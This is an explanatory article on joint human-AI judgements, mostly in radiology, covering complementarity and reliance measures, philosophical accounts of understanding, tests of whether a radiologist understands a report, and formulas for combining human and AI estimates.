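# Joint decisions by people and AI, and whether they reflect understanding

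## What is a joint human-AI judgement?

A joint human-AI judgement is a single answer or decision to which at least one person and at least one artificial intelligence (AI) system have contributed. For example, a doctor might consider a program's diagnosis before settling on her own, or a committee might amend and adopt a draft written by AI. Researchers have mostly studied how accurate such judgements are, but a judgement can be accurate even if the people involved do not understand why it is right.

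A radiologist and an AI system might both examine a scan for signs of cancer, with one report going to the patient's doctor. Some breast-cancer screening already works this way. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

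In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed the routine closely. The software tags scans that look clearly healthy as "normal". Otherwise the radiologist reads first without help. If she finds nothing and the software rates the scan highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and she accepts or rejects it. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. Correction also ran the other way: radiologists sent on some scans that the software had tagged normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. (Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.)

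The case contains three judgements: the radiologist's alone, the AI's alone, and the joint judgement in the report. The German alerts come with a record of something close to all three, because the radiologist commits to her own judgement before the alert appears. Other hospitals work in the opposite order. In the 12-hospital system studied in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), an AI drafts the whole report and the radiologist checks and edits it, so nobody knows what she would have written without the draft.

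### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. A joint judgement shows *augmentation* when it is more accurate than the person alone. It shows *complementarity*, which the paper calls synergy, when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. For the scan, augmentation means that the radiologist makes fewer mistakes with the AI than without it. Complementarity means that the hospital would do worse by using either the radiologist's answer or the AI's answer alone.

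In one experiment, people and AI working together with the same set-up did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. When sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI's help made people more accurate on the reviews, but they would have reached 73% by copying its answer every time.

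Radiologists using AI can also do better than they would alone but worse than the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed a study in which 12 radiologists diagnosed knee lesions from MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer. The radiologists were right in 76% of readings alone and 77% with the AI's answer, while the AI was right in 80%. This is augmentation by about one percentage point, without complementarity. The pattern is also common with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that combinations beat people alone on average, but did worse than the better of the two where experimenters had also tested the AI by itself.

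Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity is a modest claim because it is relative and retrospective. It is relative, so a poor radiologist and a poor program can achieve it and still perform poorly together. It is also retrospective, since no one can compute it without knowing the true diagnoses. It therefore describes a series of scans read under one way of working, rather than any individual report.

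Whether a joint judgement can be more accurate than either party's own depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases. If the AI misses exactly the tumours that the radiologist misses, it cannot help her find them. In the knee study both were wrong in 83 of 1,548 readings, not far above the 73 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. An arbiter who always picked the right party when they differed would have been right about 95% of the time. The AI was simulated, so the experimenters' design determined where it erred, and real systems may leave less room for improvement. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), an experiment on helping people decide when to believe an AI, reports gains of only 3–4% over either party, and attributes this to the small number of cases that just one party could get right.

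### Relying too much, too little, or well

*Reliance* means taking the AI's answer as the final answer. The term has a clear meaning only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. If both see a tumour, her report matches the AI's whether she relied on it or not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker goes with the AI's answer, given that her own was different.

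When the AI and the radiologist differ, she relies on it appropriately if she follows it when it is right and she would have been wrong. For example, she overlooks a tumour, the AI marks it, and she reports it. She relies on it too much if she correctly reads the scan as clear but then reports a tumour because the AI marked a harmless shadow. She relies on it too little if she overlooks a tumour and then dismisses the AI's mark. Campagner and colleagues list every combination of right and wrong, and their counts for the knee scans are below.

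| Radiologist alone | AI alone | Final answer | Readings | In the terms above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 947 | reliance undefined |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | radiologist rightly keeps her answer |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | too much reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | too little reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | reliance undefined |
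| right | right | wrong | 11 | reliance undefined |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | reliance undefined |

The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 readings, and the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 67 of them. Their main failing was switching too rarely. Their final answers were right in 248 of the 507 readings, whereas following the AI every time would have made them right in 284.

That comparison matters to a dispute over what counts as "appropriate" reliance. The definition above judges each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this rewards luck, since the radiologist cannot know at the time whether the AI is right. It proposes to call reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than she would. On that view, a radiologist who defers to a generally stronger program has acted sensibly even when it is wrong. This is a fair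 standard for blaming people, but the older definition is still the useful one for counting what happened to patients, and most experiments use it.

How often people follow the AI reveals very little by itself. In an example adapted from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI is right on two scans out of three, and the radiologist follows it on two out of three. All three reports are correct if she overrides the AI's one mistake, but only one is correct if she accepts the mistake and overrides a correct answer.

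*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. The radiologist shows this bias if she sees ordinary tissue at the marked spot but reports a lesion because the program marked it. Too much reliance is an outcome that automation bias can cause, but she might also have reached the same wrong report by honestly reassessing a difficult image. Experimenters have shown that wrong suggestions can lead even experienced radiologists away from correct readings.

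These terms come from several older fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces automation bias to aviation research, where psychologists found that crews checked less once an automated aid was watching for them. Researchers also studied the problem in control rooms. Research on advice-taking described the opposite tendency, egocentric discounting, in which people give another's opinion less weight than their own. Researchers on group decisions were already using the term "strong synergy" for a group outperforming its best member. This became a prominent standard for a person and an AI working together through research on explaining machine-learning models, notably *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which tested whether an AI's explanations help a team beat both of its members.

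### One report, several histories

A correct report can come about in several ways. In the knee study, 1,196 final answers were correct. The radiologist and the AI had both been right in 947 of these, only the radiologist in 202, only the AI in 46, and neither in one. The diagnosis is worded the same in each case, so a surgeon who receives it can't tell from the wording who had been right.

The 947 successes in which the radiologist's first answer matched the AI's are the hardest to interpret, and they make up nearly four-fifths of all successes. One radiologist may have compared the AI's answer with her own and looked again at the doubtful places. Another may have stopped thinking as soon as the two matched, and a third may never have looked at the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from the result when the first answer and the advice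 coincide.

It is even harder to tell what a radiologist contributed to a report that an AI drafted. Huang and colleagues had radiologists grade 800 radiograph reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft, and the graders rated the two groups alike for clinical accuracy and text quality. Later corrections were similarly rare, with 17 in 11,980 reports with the draft and 16 in 11,980 without. This is good news about quality, but it also means that a careful expert reading the finished reports would see no difference in standard between the two groups. The hospital's logs record edits (typically about 31 changes per 100 drafted words for chest images), but the radiologist may have either checked an unedited sentence carefully or skipped it.

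Even a full log of the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer does not show why a person changed their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's assessment. Some said the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their first impression, and the rest gave other or unclear reasons. A log would show the same revision for all of them. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. People don't always report their own reasoning accurately, so the proportions deserve some caution, but looking at the image again is clearly different from deferring to the AI.

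### Correct, agreed, understood

A radiology report is *correct* if it matches the patient's condition. It is *agreed* if the radiologist and the AI reach the same finding. It is *understood* if someone involved grasps why the finding holds, well enough to say what would change it and to notice when it fails. Testing for this is a separate problem. A report can have any one of these properties without the other two.

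A joint judgement can be correct without reflecting agreement or understanding. Suppose an AI marks a shadow as a tumour, and the radiologist rejects the mark because she rejects nearly everything this program marks. The patient is healthy, so the judgement is correct, but the radiologist could not have said what was wrong with this mark in particular.

Sometimes the person and the AI only agree. For example, the AI gives a scan a low risk score, the radiologist relies on the score instead of looking properly, and both miss a cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a less obvious case, in which an earlier ultrasound has reported a lesion in the left breast. The radiologist and the AI both find it on the mammogram, and the radiologist, satisfied, stops searching. They are right about the lesion, but the report is wrong because it leaves out a small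 cluster of suspicious calcium specks in the other breast.

The strength of agreement between a person and an AI as evidence depends on whether the person made a judgement before seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a screening study in which the radiologists did not see the AI's result, so a match meant that they and the AI had reached the same conclusion separately. A match is weaker evidence if the radiologist has already studied the AI's mark. If the AI has drafted the report, she can produce a match simply by leaving the draft unchanged.

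The "understood only" case is odd because, strictly speaking, nobody can understand why a false report is true. But a radiologist can grasp how the evidence bears on her answer and still be wrong through bad luck. Suppose the AI flags a mass. She overrules it because the edges are smooth and the mass has not changed in four years, and she notes that any growth would make her reconsider. A biopsy then finds cancer. She was wrong and the AI disagreed with her, but she knows which of her reasons failed and can use that on the next scan.

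A report that is correct and agreed but not understood should cause the most concern. For example, the radiologist accepts a correct alert and describes the marked lesion in the standard vocabulary without understanding why it is suspicious, and the biopsy confirms the finding. This is a success by any measure of accuracy or agreement. Her lack of understanding may go unnoticed until the hospital buys a new scanner, the vendor updates the software, or a surgeon asks why this lesion worried her and the one beside it did not.

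## What would show that a joint judgement rests on understanding?

A patient whose doctor tells her that a lump is benign can know that it is benign without understanding why. Her knowledge can consist of that one fact, but understanding involves seeing how facts depend on one another and is usually harder to get. The contrast is old, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think that "understanding" translates Plato's and Aristotle's word *episteme* better than "knowledge" does.

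Jonathan Kvanvig, one of the philosophers who revived the topic, describes understanding as grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Stephen Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of causes, where changing one thing changes some others but not all. Someone who understands can anticipate those changes. Catherine Elgin stresses that a person who grasps the connections can apply them to new cases, as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

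Understanding a mammogram might mean connecting a mass's spiky edge to the way a tumour grows into the tissue around it, and finding a smooth-edged mass less worrying for the same reason. A medical secretary who types up the report can know that the mass is suspicious without making these connections.

Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* gives a minimal account of understanding that leaves most of the disputes open. To understand why something is so, a person must represent it together with reasons for it, get it right, and grasp how the reasons support it. Philosophers argue most about the grasping. A person may not be able to tell whether she has grasped the connection, because she can feel that she understands when the explanation is bad, and lack that feeling when it is good. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is no more transparent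 than knowledge is. So to find out whether a radiologist understands her report, we have to look at what she can do.

### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2015), lists six abilities and holds that a person who understands why something is so has some or all of them. Suppose that a mass needs a biopsy because it has a spiky edge and has grown since the last scan. On Hills's list, a radiologist who understands this can:

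- follow a colleague's explanation of why the mass needs a biopsy;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the mass needs a biopsy when she learns about the edge and the growth;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar mass with somewhat different features;
- supply the right reasons when she learns only that this mass needs a biopsy;
- supply the right reasons for the similar mass too.

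Hills argues that hearing the explanation from someone else is not enough to produce these abilities. In her moral example, I might accept on your word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a vague sense of why that duty makes giving right. If understanding is an ability, you can't give it to me just by stating the explanation. I can therefore gain knowledge from your testimony without gaining understanding.

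An AI's output is much like testimony in this respect. A message such as "suspicious mass, spiky margin" contains a conclusion and a reason, and a radiologist could repeat both without having any other ability on the list.

Grimm has a good reply to Hills. Testimony can give understanding to a listener who has the background for it. If I ask why you are late and you say "traffic", I understand at once because I already know that traffic delays journeys. In the same way, an AI message could give an experienced radiologist an understanding of the lesion, while a hospital administrator would learn from it only that the lesion is suspicious. So we can't tell whether a radiologist understands her reason just from the fact that she got it from the AI.

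Other critics question the list itself. In *Understanding: not know-how*, Emily Sullivan accepts that abilities such as explaining and drawing conclusions are part of understanding, but argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of abilities. If she is right, a tester can still look for the same abilities under another name. Paulina Sliwa's objection could matter more. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow and cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. If something similar holds in medicine, a radiologist who has read tens of thousands of scans might understand more than she can put into words.

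### Who could hold the understanding?

The radiologist is the obvious candidate, because she can have every ability on Hills's list and a surgeon can phone her with a question. The main objection is that she depends on other experts at almost every step. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point about science in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. He concluded that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knower is the whole community of researchers. A radiologist did not run the studies that link certain calcium specks to cancer, and she probably couldn't derive an MRI image from the physics of the scanner, but nobody would understand any diagnosis if understanding required all of that.

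This objection works only against a very demanding idea of individual understanding. Boyd treats understanding as a matter of degree, and Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, add that the amount needed depends on the person and the purpose. In their example, a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities. Similarly, a radiologist might need to explain why a particular lesion looks malignant and know whom to ask about the rest.

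The AI could also be the one that understands. A large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, can explain a finding in several ways and draw conclusions about an altered case. Most people would say that a person who did this understood the finding. The best-known objection to saying the same of an AI is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also handles symbols by their shape alone.

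The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which does understand it. No test of behaviour could settle this argument, since Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect.

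A hospital can leave open whether an AI understands, because the AI's understanding, if it has any, would not automatically become the radiologist's. Zhu and colleagues make this point about sophisticated internal representations in general. The radiologist can herself be in the position of the man in the Chinese room if she turns the AI's marks into standard report vocabulary by following rules that mean nothing to her.

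A third possibility is that the understanding belongs to the radiologist and the AI together, or to a whole clinical team. In 1995 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described the classic case, in which the crew of the USS Palau, a US Navy ship, brought it safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. No one on the bridge could have done it alone. Different people took bearings, plotted them and steered, and Hutchins held that some of the thinking took place both inside and outside their heads. The crew's success required knowledge that no member had in full, so it is natural to credit the crew as a whole with that knowledge.

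Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a related argument in "The Extended Mind" (1998), using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook much as other people look it up in memory. They argued that the notebook entry counts as one of his beliefs, partly because he always has the notebook with him and automatically trusts what he finds there. Someone could extend the argument to a radiologist and her software. But critics object that constantly using a tool doesn't make it part of your mind. The condition of automatic trust is also a problem here, because a radiologist who endorsed the AI's answers as readily as Otto endorses his notebook might well be showing automation bias. Besides, an address is a single fact, which is much easier to store outside your head than a grasp of how facts fit together.

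Boyd argues that a group doesn't necessarily understand something just because all or most of its members do. He imagines two historians who study the fall of Rome. One thinks that the main cause was barbarian invasion and the other thinks that it was corruption. In his example, either cause would have been sufficient, so each historian partly understands why Rome fell. As a pair, though, they can't give a consistent explanation or agree on what lessons to draw. A radiologist and an AI that both recommend a biopsy, for different and equally good reasons, could be in the same situation.

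Counting votes on each reason separately doesn't help much. Suppose three doctors recommend a biopsy. One accepts that the mass has a spiky edge but denies that it has grown, another accepts the growth but denies the spiky edge, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each reason, but only one doctor recommends the biopsy for both reasons. Whether the group grasps the full case depends on which votes are counted, and Boyd sees no obvious way to choose.

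On the alternative view, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd favours this view but admits a serious difficulty, which he calls the problem of distributed grasping: if no individual sees how the reasons support the conclusion, it is hard to say what it means for the group to see it. He proposes that the group's grasp consists in the way its members depend on one another. *A conceptual defense for when groups should be regarded as epistemic agents* (2020) instead adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, a group understands if treating it as something with beliefs, aims and ways of solving problems explains or predicts its behaviour in a way that facts about the individual members do not. That would justify talking about a team's understanding, but the hospital couldn't use it to work out which abilities the team would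 keep if it lost its software or its most experienced doctor.

Zhu and colleagues offer a definition that is easier to check. A group has collective understanding if its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can keep this up as evidence and membership change. It needs neither consensus nor a member who understands everything. By this standard, a radiologist and an AI whose answers she merely accepts would not qualify, because she has no way to examine a disagreement with it. (What two parties must take each other to know before they share an understanding is a further question, about common ground.)

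Finally, a joint judgement may succeed even though nobody involved understands it. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a calculator does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. A screening programme could find cancers similarly if its software sorts images by statistical pattern and its radiologist accepts every alert above a certain score. Whether reliability could make up for the missing understanding is a separate question.

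Dennett also thought that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees, which is a difficulty for this position. If so, enough of the right competences would produce some comprehension. Anyone who claims that nobody understands a judgement has to show which abilities the people and the machine lack, not just that a machine was involved.

### Understanding the lesion without understanding the software

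Understanding a case is different from understanding the AI that helped to judge it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A radiologist might understand why a lesion is suspicious but have little idea how the AI found it, while an engineer might know the software in detail but be unable to say anything useful about the lesion.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can use a model to understand something in the world without knowing how it carries out each computation. She begins with a simple simulation that the economist Thomas Schelling first ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves to the nearest empty space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. To learn from the simulation, you don't need to know the order in which the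 counters moved or the programming language of a computer version.

The simulation shows only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. To explain why real neighbourhoods are segregated, researchers also need evidence that people actually move because of such preferences. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and argues that it limits understanding more than the hidden details of the computation do. Jensen (2025) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that other philosophers commonly echo this view.

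Sullivan applies the argument to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of over 700,000 patients. They tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. One of the modellers said that they could build such models without knowing how the models work. Sullivan argues that the model still shows that a wide range of diseases can be predicted from medical records. Knowing every numerical weight inside it wouldn't add to that. To understand why certain entries in a record go with a certain disease, doctors would need medical evidence that the model has picked up a real cause or sign rather than an accident of the data.

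She makes an exception for a total black box, where people know only what goes in and comes out. Some general knowledge of the model is necessary, if only to rule out bad shortcuts. For example, a program that seems to tell wolves from dogs may really be detecting snow in the background. Researchers can sometimes catch this with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the program's answer.

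The argument is persuasive for researchers studying a disease, but a radiologist usually wants to know why *this* patient's scan is suspicious. Sullivan concedes that Deep Patient gives no satisfying explanation of why a particular patient developed a particular problem. An AI's mark can direct the radiologist to the right part of the image, but most of her understanding of the lesion still has to come from the image and from established medical knowledge of such lesions. Understanding the AI instead helps her judge when to believe it.

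### Five tests

These theories differ over what understanding is, but they largely agree on what a person who has it can do, and five tests follow from them. An examiner can give all five to the radiologist. If the claim is that the radiologist and the AI understand as a pair, the examiner can repeat most of the tests with both together. If the pair passes and the radiologist alone fails, the pair may still count as understanding on Hutchins's view, but the hospital now knows which abilities it would lose without the software.

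The *changed-case test* comes from Grimm's idea that a person who understands can anticipate the effects of a change. Take the radiologist who overruled the AI because a mass had smooth edges and had not changed in four years. The examiner asks what she would conclude if the edge were spiky, if the mass had doubled in size, or if the patient had once had surgery at that spot, since scars can imitate tumours. Some of the changes should not affect her conclusion, such as moving the mass to the other breast. The questions have to be about the patient, because predicting what the AI would say about the altered scan would show that she understands the AI, not the patient's case. Even a perfect score might come from memorised rules, such as "spiky means biopsy", that she could not justify or safely apply to an unusual patient.

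In the *planted-error test*, the examiner puts a mistake into the AI's contribution and sees whether the radiologist finds it. For example, a draft report might state that a mass is unchanged when the earlier scan shows that it has grown. The test checks one part of understanding, the ability to notice when an answer fails. This fits the philosopher Kareem Khalifa's view, which Boyd describes, that grasping involves reliably telling good explanations from bad ones. The examiner should use old scans, so that no patient receives the false report, and should include plenty of correct drafts, because otherwise a radiologist who rejects nearly everything would pass. Finding the error still doesn't prove that she understands the lesion, because she may have noticed only that two dates or measurements didn't match. She may also search much harder in a test than in her routine work.

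In the *unaided-explanation test*, a person must explain the matter in her own words, as Hills requires, without the AI there to supply them. The examiner might ask a radiologist why one lesion needs a biopsy and the lesion beside it does not. A good answer connects what is visible on the scan to the difference in risk. However, Zhu and colleagues warn that assessors can mistake rehearsed responses for understanding, and a radiologist who has read hundreds of AI explanations will know what a good one sounds like. She may also have invented the explanation after reaching her decision. Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because some philosophers tie understanding closely to being able to state one's reasons, whereas Grimm allows that it can be inarticulate. An expert who explains badly should therefore get a chance to show what she knows in another way.

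For the *new-case test*, the radiologist reads a fresh scan of the same kind without the AI. If the AI helped her recognise a cluster of calcium specks as suspicious, she might next see a cluster with a slightly different shape in denser tissue. Hills's list includes this step from one case to a similar one, and Elgin's mechanic does the same with an unfamiliar engine. One scan is too few, because a person guessing between "biopsy" and "no biopsy" has an even chance of being right once, but only a 1 in 32 chance of being right five times in a row. Success on many scans would show that the radiologist has a skill, but she may have had it before the AI arrived, and she may not have used it in the joint judgement that prompted the test. She could also be matching patterns accurately without knowing why they indicate cancer.

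In the *source test*, an examiner asks the radiologist whether each of her reasons came from her own look at the scan, an earlier ultrasound, a colleague or the AI. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters to understanding. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a history book into a truth, and holds that this reader could come to understand the history. Grimm and others deny that anyone can gain understanding through luck of that kind. The origin of the reasons matters to a joint judgement in any case, because copied reasons add no independent support. If the hospital recorded the radiologist's own first reading, as in the German screening programme, the examiner can check her account against it. But passing this test does not show that she understands, because she can pass by truthfully saying that all her reasons came from the AI and that she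 doesn't know whether they are good.

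## How are human and AI contributions combined into one judgement?

An examiner could easily find out which of a radiologist's reasons came from the AI in some hospitals but hardly at all in others, depending on who saw what, and in what order, before the report became final. Researchers have mainly studied five arrangements: a rule merges two separate judgements, the AI advises a person who decides, software sends each case to either the person or the AI, the two exchange estimates until they agree, or an AI agent does the work for a person to approve. Real systems often mix these arrangements.

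### Merging separate judgements by a rule

In this arrangement, the radiologist and the AI examine the scan without seeing each other's answers, and a formula combines their answers into one. The simplest formula is a majority vote. It needs at least three voters, because one person and one AI who disagree would tie, and it ignores how sure each voter was.

If the judges give probabilities, the formula can average them. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 70% and the AI puts it at 80%. The plain average is 75%, or about 77% if the hospital gives the AI twice as much weight. An average can never exceed the higher estimate, but if the radiologist and the AI have found different signs of cancer, the combined probability should be higher than either estimate.

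Adding *log-odds* solves this problem. Odds compare the chance of cancer with the chance of no cancer, so 70% is 7 to 3 (about 2.33) and 80% is 4 to 1. If cancer was as likely as not before anyone looked, and the two judges' evidence is independent, the combined odds are 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of about 90%. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds (0.85 + 1.39 ≈ 2.23).

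Counting patients makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist's sign appears in 70% of the patients with cancer and 30% of the others, and the AI's sign appears in 80% and 20%. If the signs are independent within each group, both appear in 280 patients with cancer and 30 without. So 280 of the 310 patients with both signs, or about 90%, have cancer.

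The starting odds matter too. If only 10% of such patients have cancer, the same reports of 70% and 80% combine to about 99%. Lower starting odds give a higher result here because a judge who goes from 10% to 70% must have found much stronger evidence than one who goes from 50% to 70%.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend rules that can make a person more confident than anyone was at the start. They call this rise in confidence "synergy", a word Vaccaro and colleagues use for a gain in accuracy.

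Now suppose that the radiologist and the AI both based their estimates on the same spiky edge. It is only one sign of cancer, and a second judge looking at it doesn't make it stronger. If both give 70% after using exactly the same evidence in the same way, the joint estimate should still be 70%. Multiplying their odds would wrongly give 49 to 9, or about 84%. If one gives 70% and the other 80%, they disagree about what the edge implies, and a sensible joint estimate would normally lie between the two.

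*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a review of such formulas, similarly concludes that multiplying suits judges with private information, while a geometric average suits judges who share their information. Here, a geometric average amounts to averaging the log-odds instead of adding them, which gives about 75%. The review argues that the ordinary average can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of reaching the truth.

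Most real cases fall in between. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, but she also knows the patient's history, and the AI has learned from many more scans. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a cautious rule for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. The radiologist works out what the AI would usually estimate, given her own estimate, and adjusts only for the difference between that and its actual estimate. Suppose she measures a lesion at 20 mm, and the AI usually gives 18 mm for lesions she measures at 20 mm. If it gives 24 mm today, that is 6 mm more than expected, and she might add a quarter of the difference to reach 21.5 mm. Byun and Wilder prove that a small enough adjustment improves her estimates on average, provided that the AI's estimates track the truth to some minimum degree and that the two do not tend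 to err in the same direction.

Often the AI gives a probability but the person gives only an answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) combines the two using a record of the person's past answers. For example, a radiologist might have called 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions "malignant" in the past. For a new lesion, the AI gives a 40% chance of cancer and she says "malignant". The weight for cancer is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and for no cancer 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the combined chance of cancer is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%.

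*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this method assumes the person's answers are independent of the AI's, so it also double-counts shared evidence. The same paper describes training a second model on past pairs of answers instead. In principle, this model can learn how often the person and the AI are both wrong.

With three judges, the order of merging can change the result. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore treats different orders as different protocols. Suppose an expert says 90%, her assistant 60% and the AI 30%. If each step takes a plain average, whoever comes in last gets half the total weight. The result is then 52.5% if the expert and the assistant combine first (75%) and the AI comes in last, but 67.5% if the assistant and the AI combine first (45%) and the expert comes in last.

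Merging by rule requires the radiologist to make a complete judgement of her own, but she doesn't need to understand the AI's contribution or even see it. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the multiplying rule in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances. It adds only the weight of that evidence, so if a surgeon asks why the report gives 90%, the radiologist can explain her own 70%, but nobody can explain the increase from 70% to 90%.

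### Advising a person who decides

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that in most current systems, people validate, override or defer to an AI's recommendation. Psychologists were already studying the same arrangement between people as a *judge-advisor system*, in which the advisor offers input and the judge alone makes the final decision. When a radiologist reviews an AI's recommendation, the AI is the advisor and the radiologist is the judge.

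The usual measure of the advisor's influence is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI, 0.5 if she had averaged the two estimates, and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. Egocentric discounting, which psychologists find between people, appears as a weight below 0.5 when the advisor is at least as good as the judge.

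Like reliance, the measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If she starts at 78%, sees 80% and ends at 82%, the weight is 2, although she has moved only four percentage points. Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. A group average of 0.25 could result from everyone moving a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate, or from one person in four copying it and the rest ignoring it.

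Experimenters can calculate the weight of advice only in the *human-first* order, which the German screening programme uses. In the *AI-first* order, the radiologist sees the AI's answer along with the scan. Experimenters can then compare radiologists who had the advice with others who didn't, but they can't measure how much the advice changed any one radiologist's judgement.

The human-first order takes longer than the AI-first order and may make her reluctant to abandon her first answer. In the AI-first order, the AI's answer may affect where she looks and when she stops looking. Finding out which order leads to better decisions requires experiments.

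Taking advice well requires more understanding than supplying a number to a formula, because the radiologist has to combine the two judgements herself. She needs a sense of how strong her own evidence is, how reliable the AI is on cases like this, and how much of the AI's evidence she already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who counts test results twice because she doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of them. They call this *correlation neglect*, and in their mathematical model it can make a physician's decisions worse with informative advice than with none. A physician can also trust the AI's assessment over her own when the AI lacks important information about the patient.

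Software might help with this by showing her what the recommendation leaves out. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) consider a clinician who has a risk score for heart trouble, computed from an X-ray, and a written radiology report. They trained a language model to pick out only the findings in the report that would improve her decision beyond what the score already offers. For one test, they built scores that ignored fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, so they knew which findings the model should pick out. An ordinary explanation of the score would not have helped the clinician, because it would have covered only the evidence the score used.

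### Sending each case to the person or the AI

Under *deferral*, software assigns each case to an algorithm or a person. Some online platforms already moderate content roughly this way, with an algorithm removing obvious violations and a team of people reviewing the rest.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method called *learning to defer*. For each case, the AI either gives the final answer or outputs "PASS" and leaves the decision to a person. Earlier methods for teaching an AI when to pass applied a fixed penalty for every case it handed over, as if the person were always equally accurate. Learning to defer replaces that fixed penalty with one based on the errors the person actually makes.

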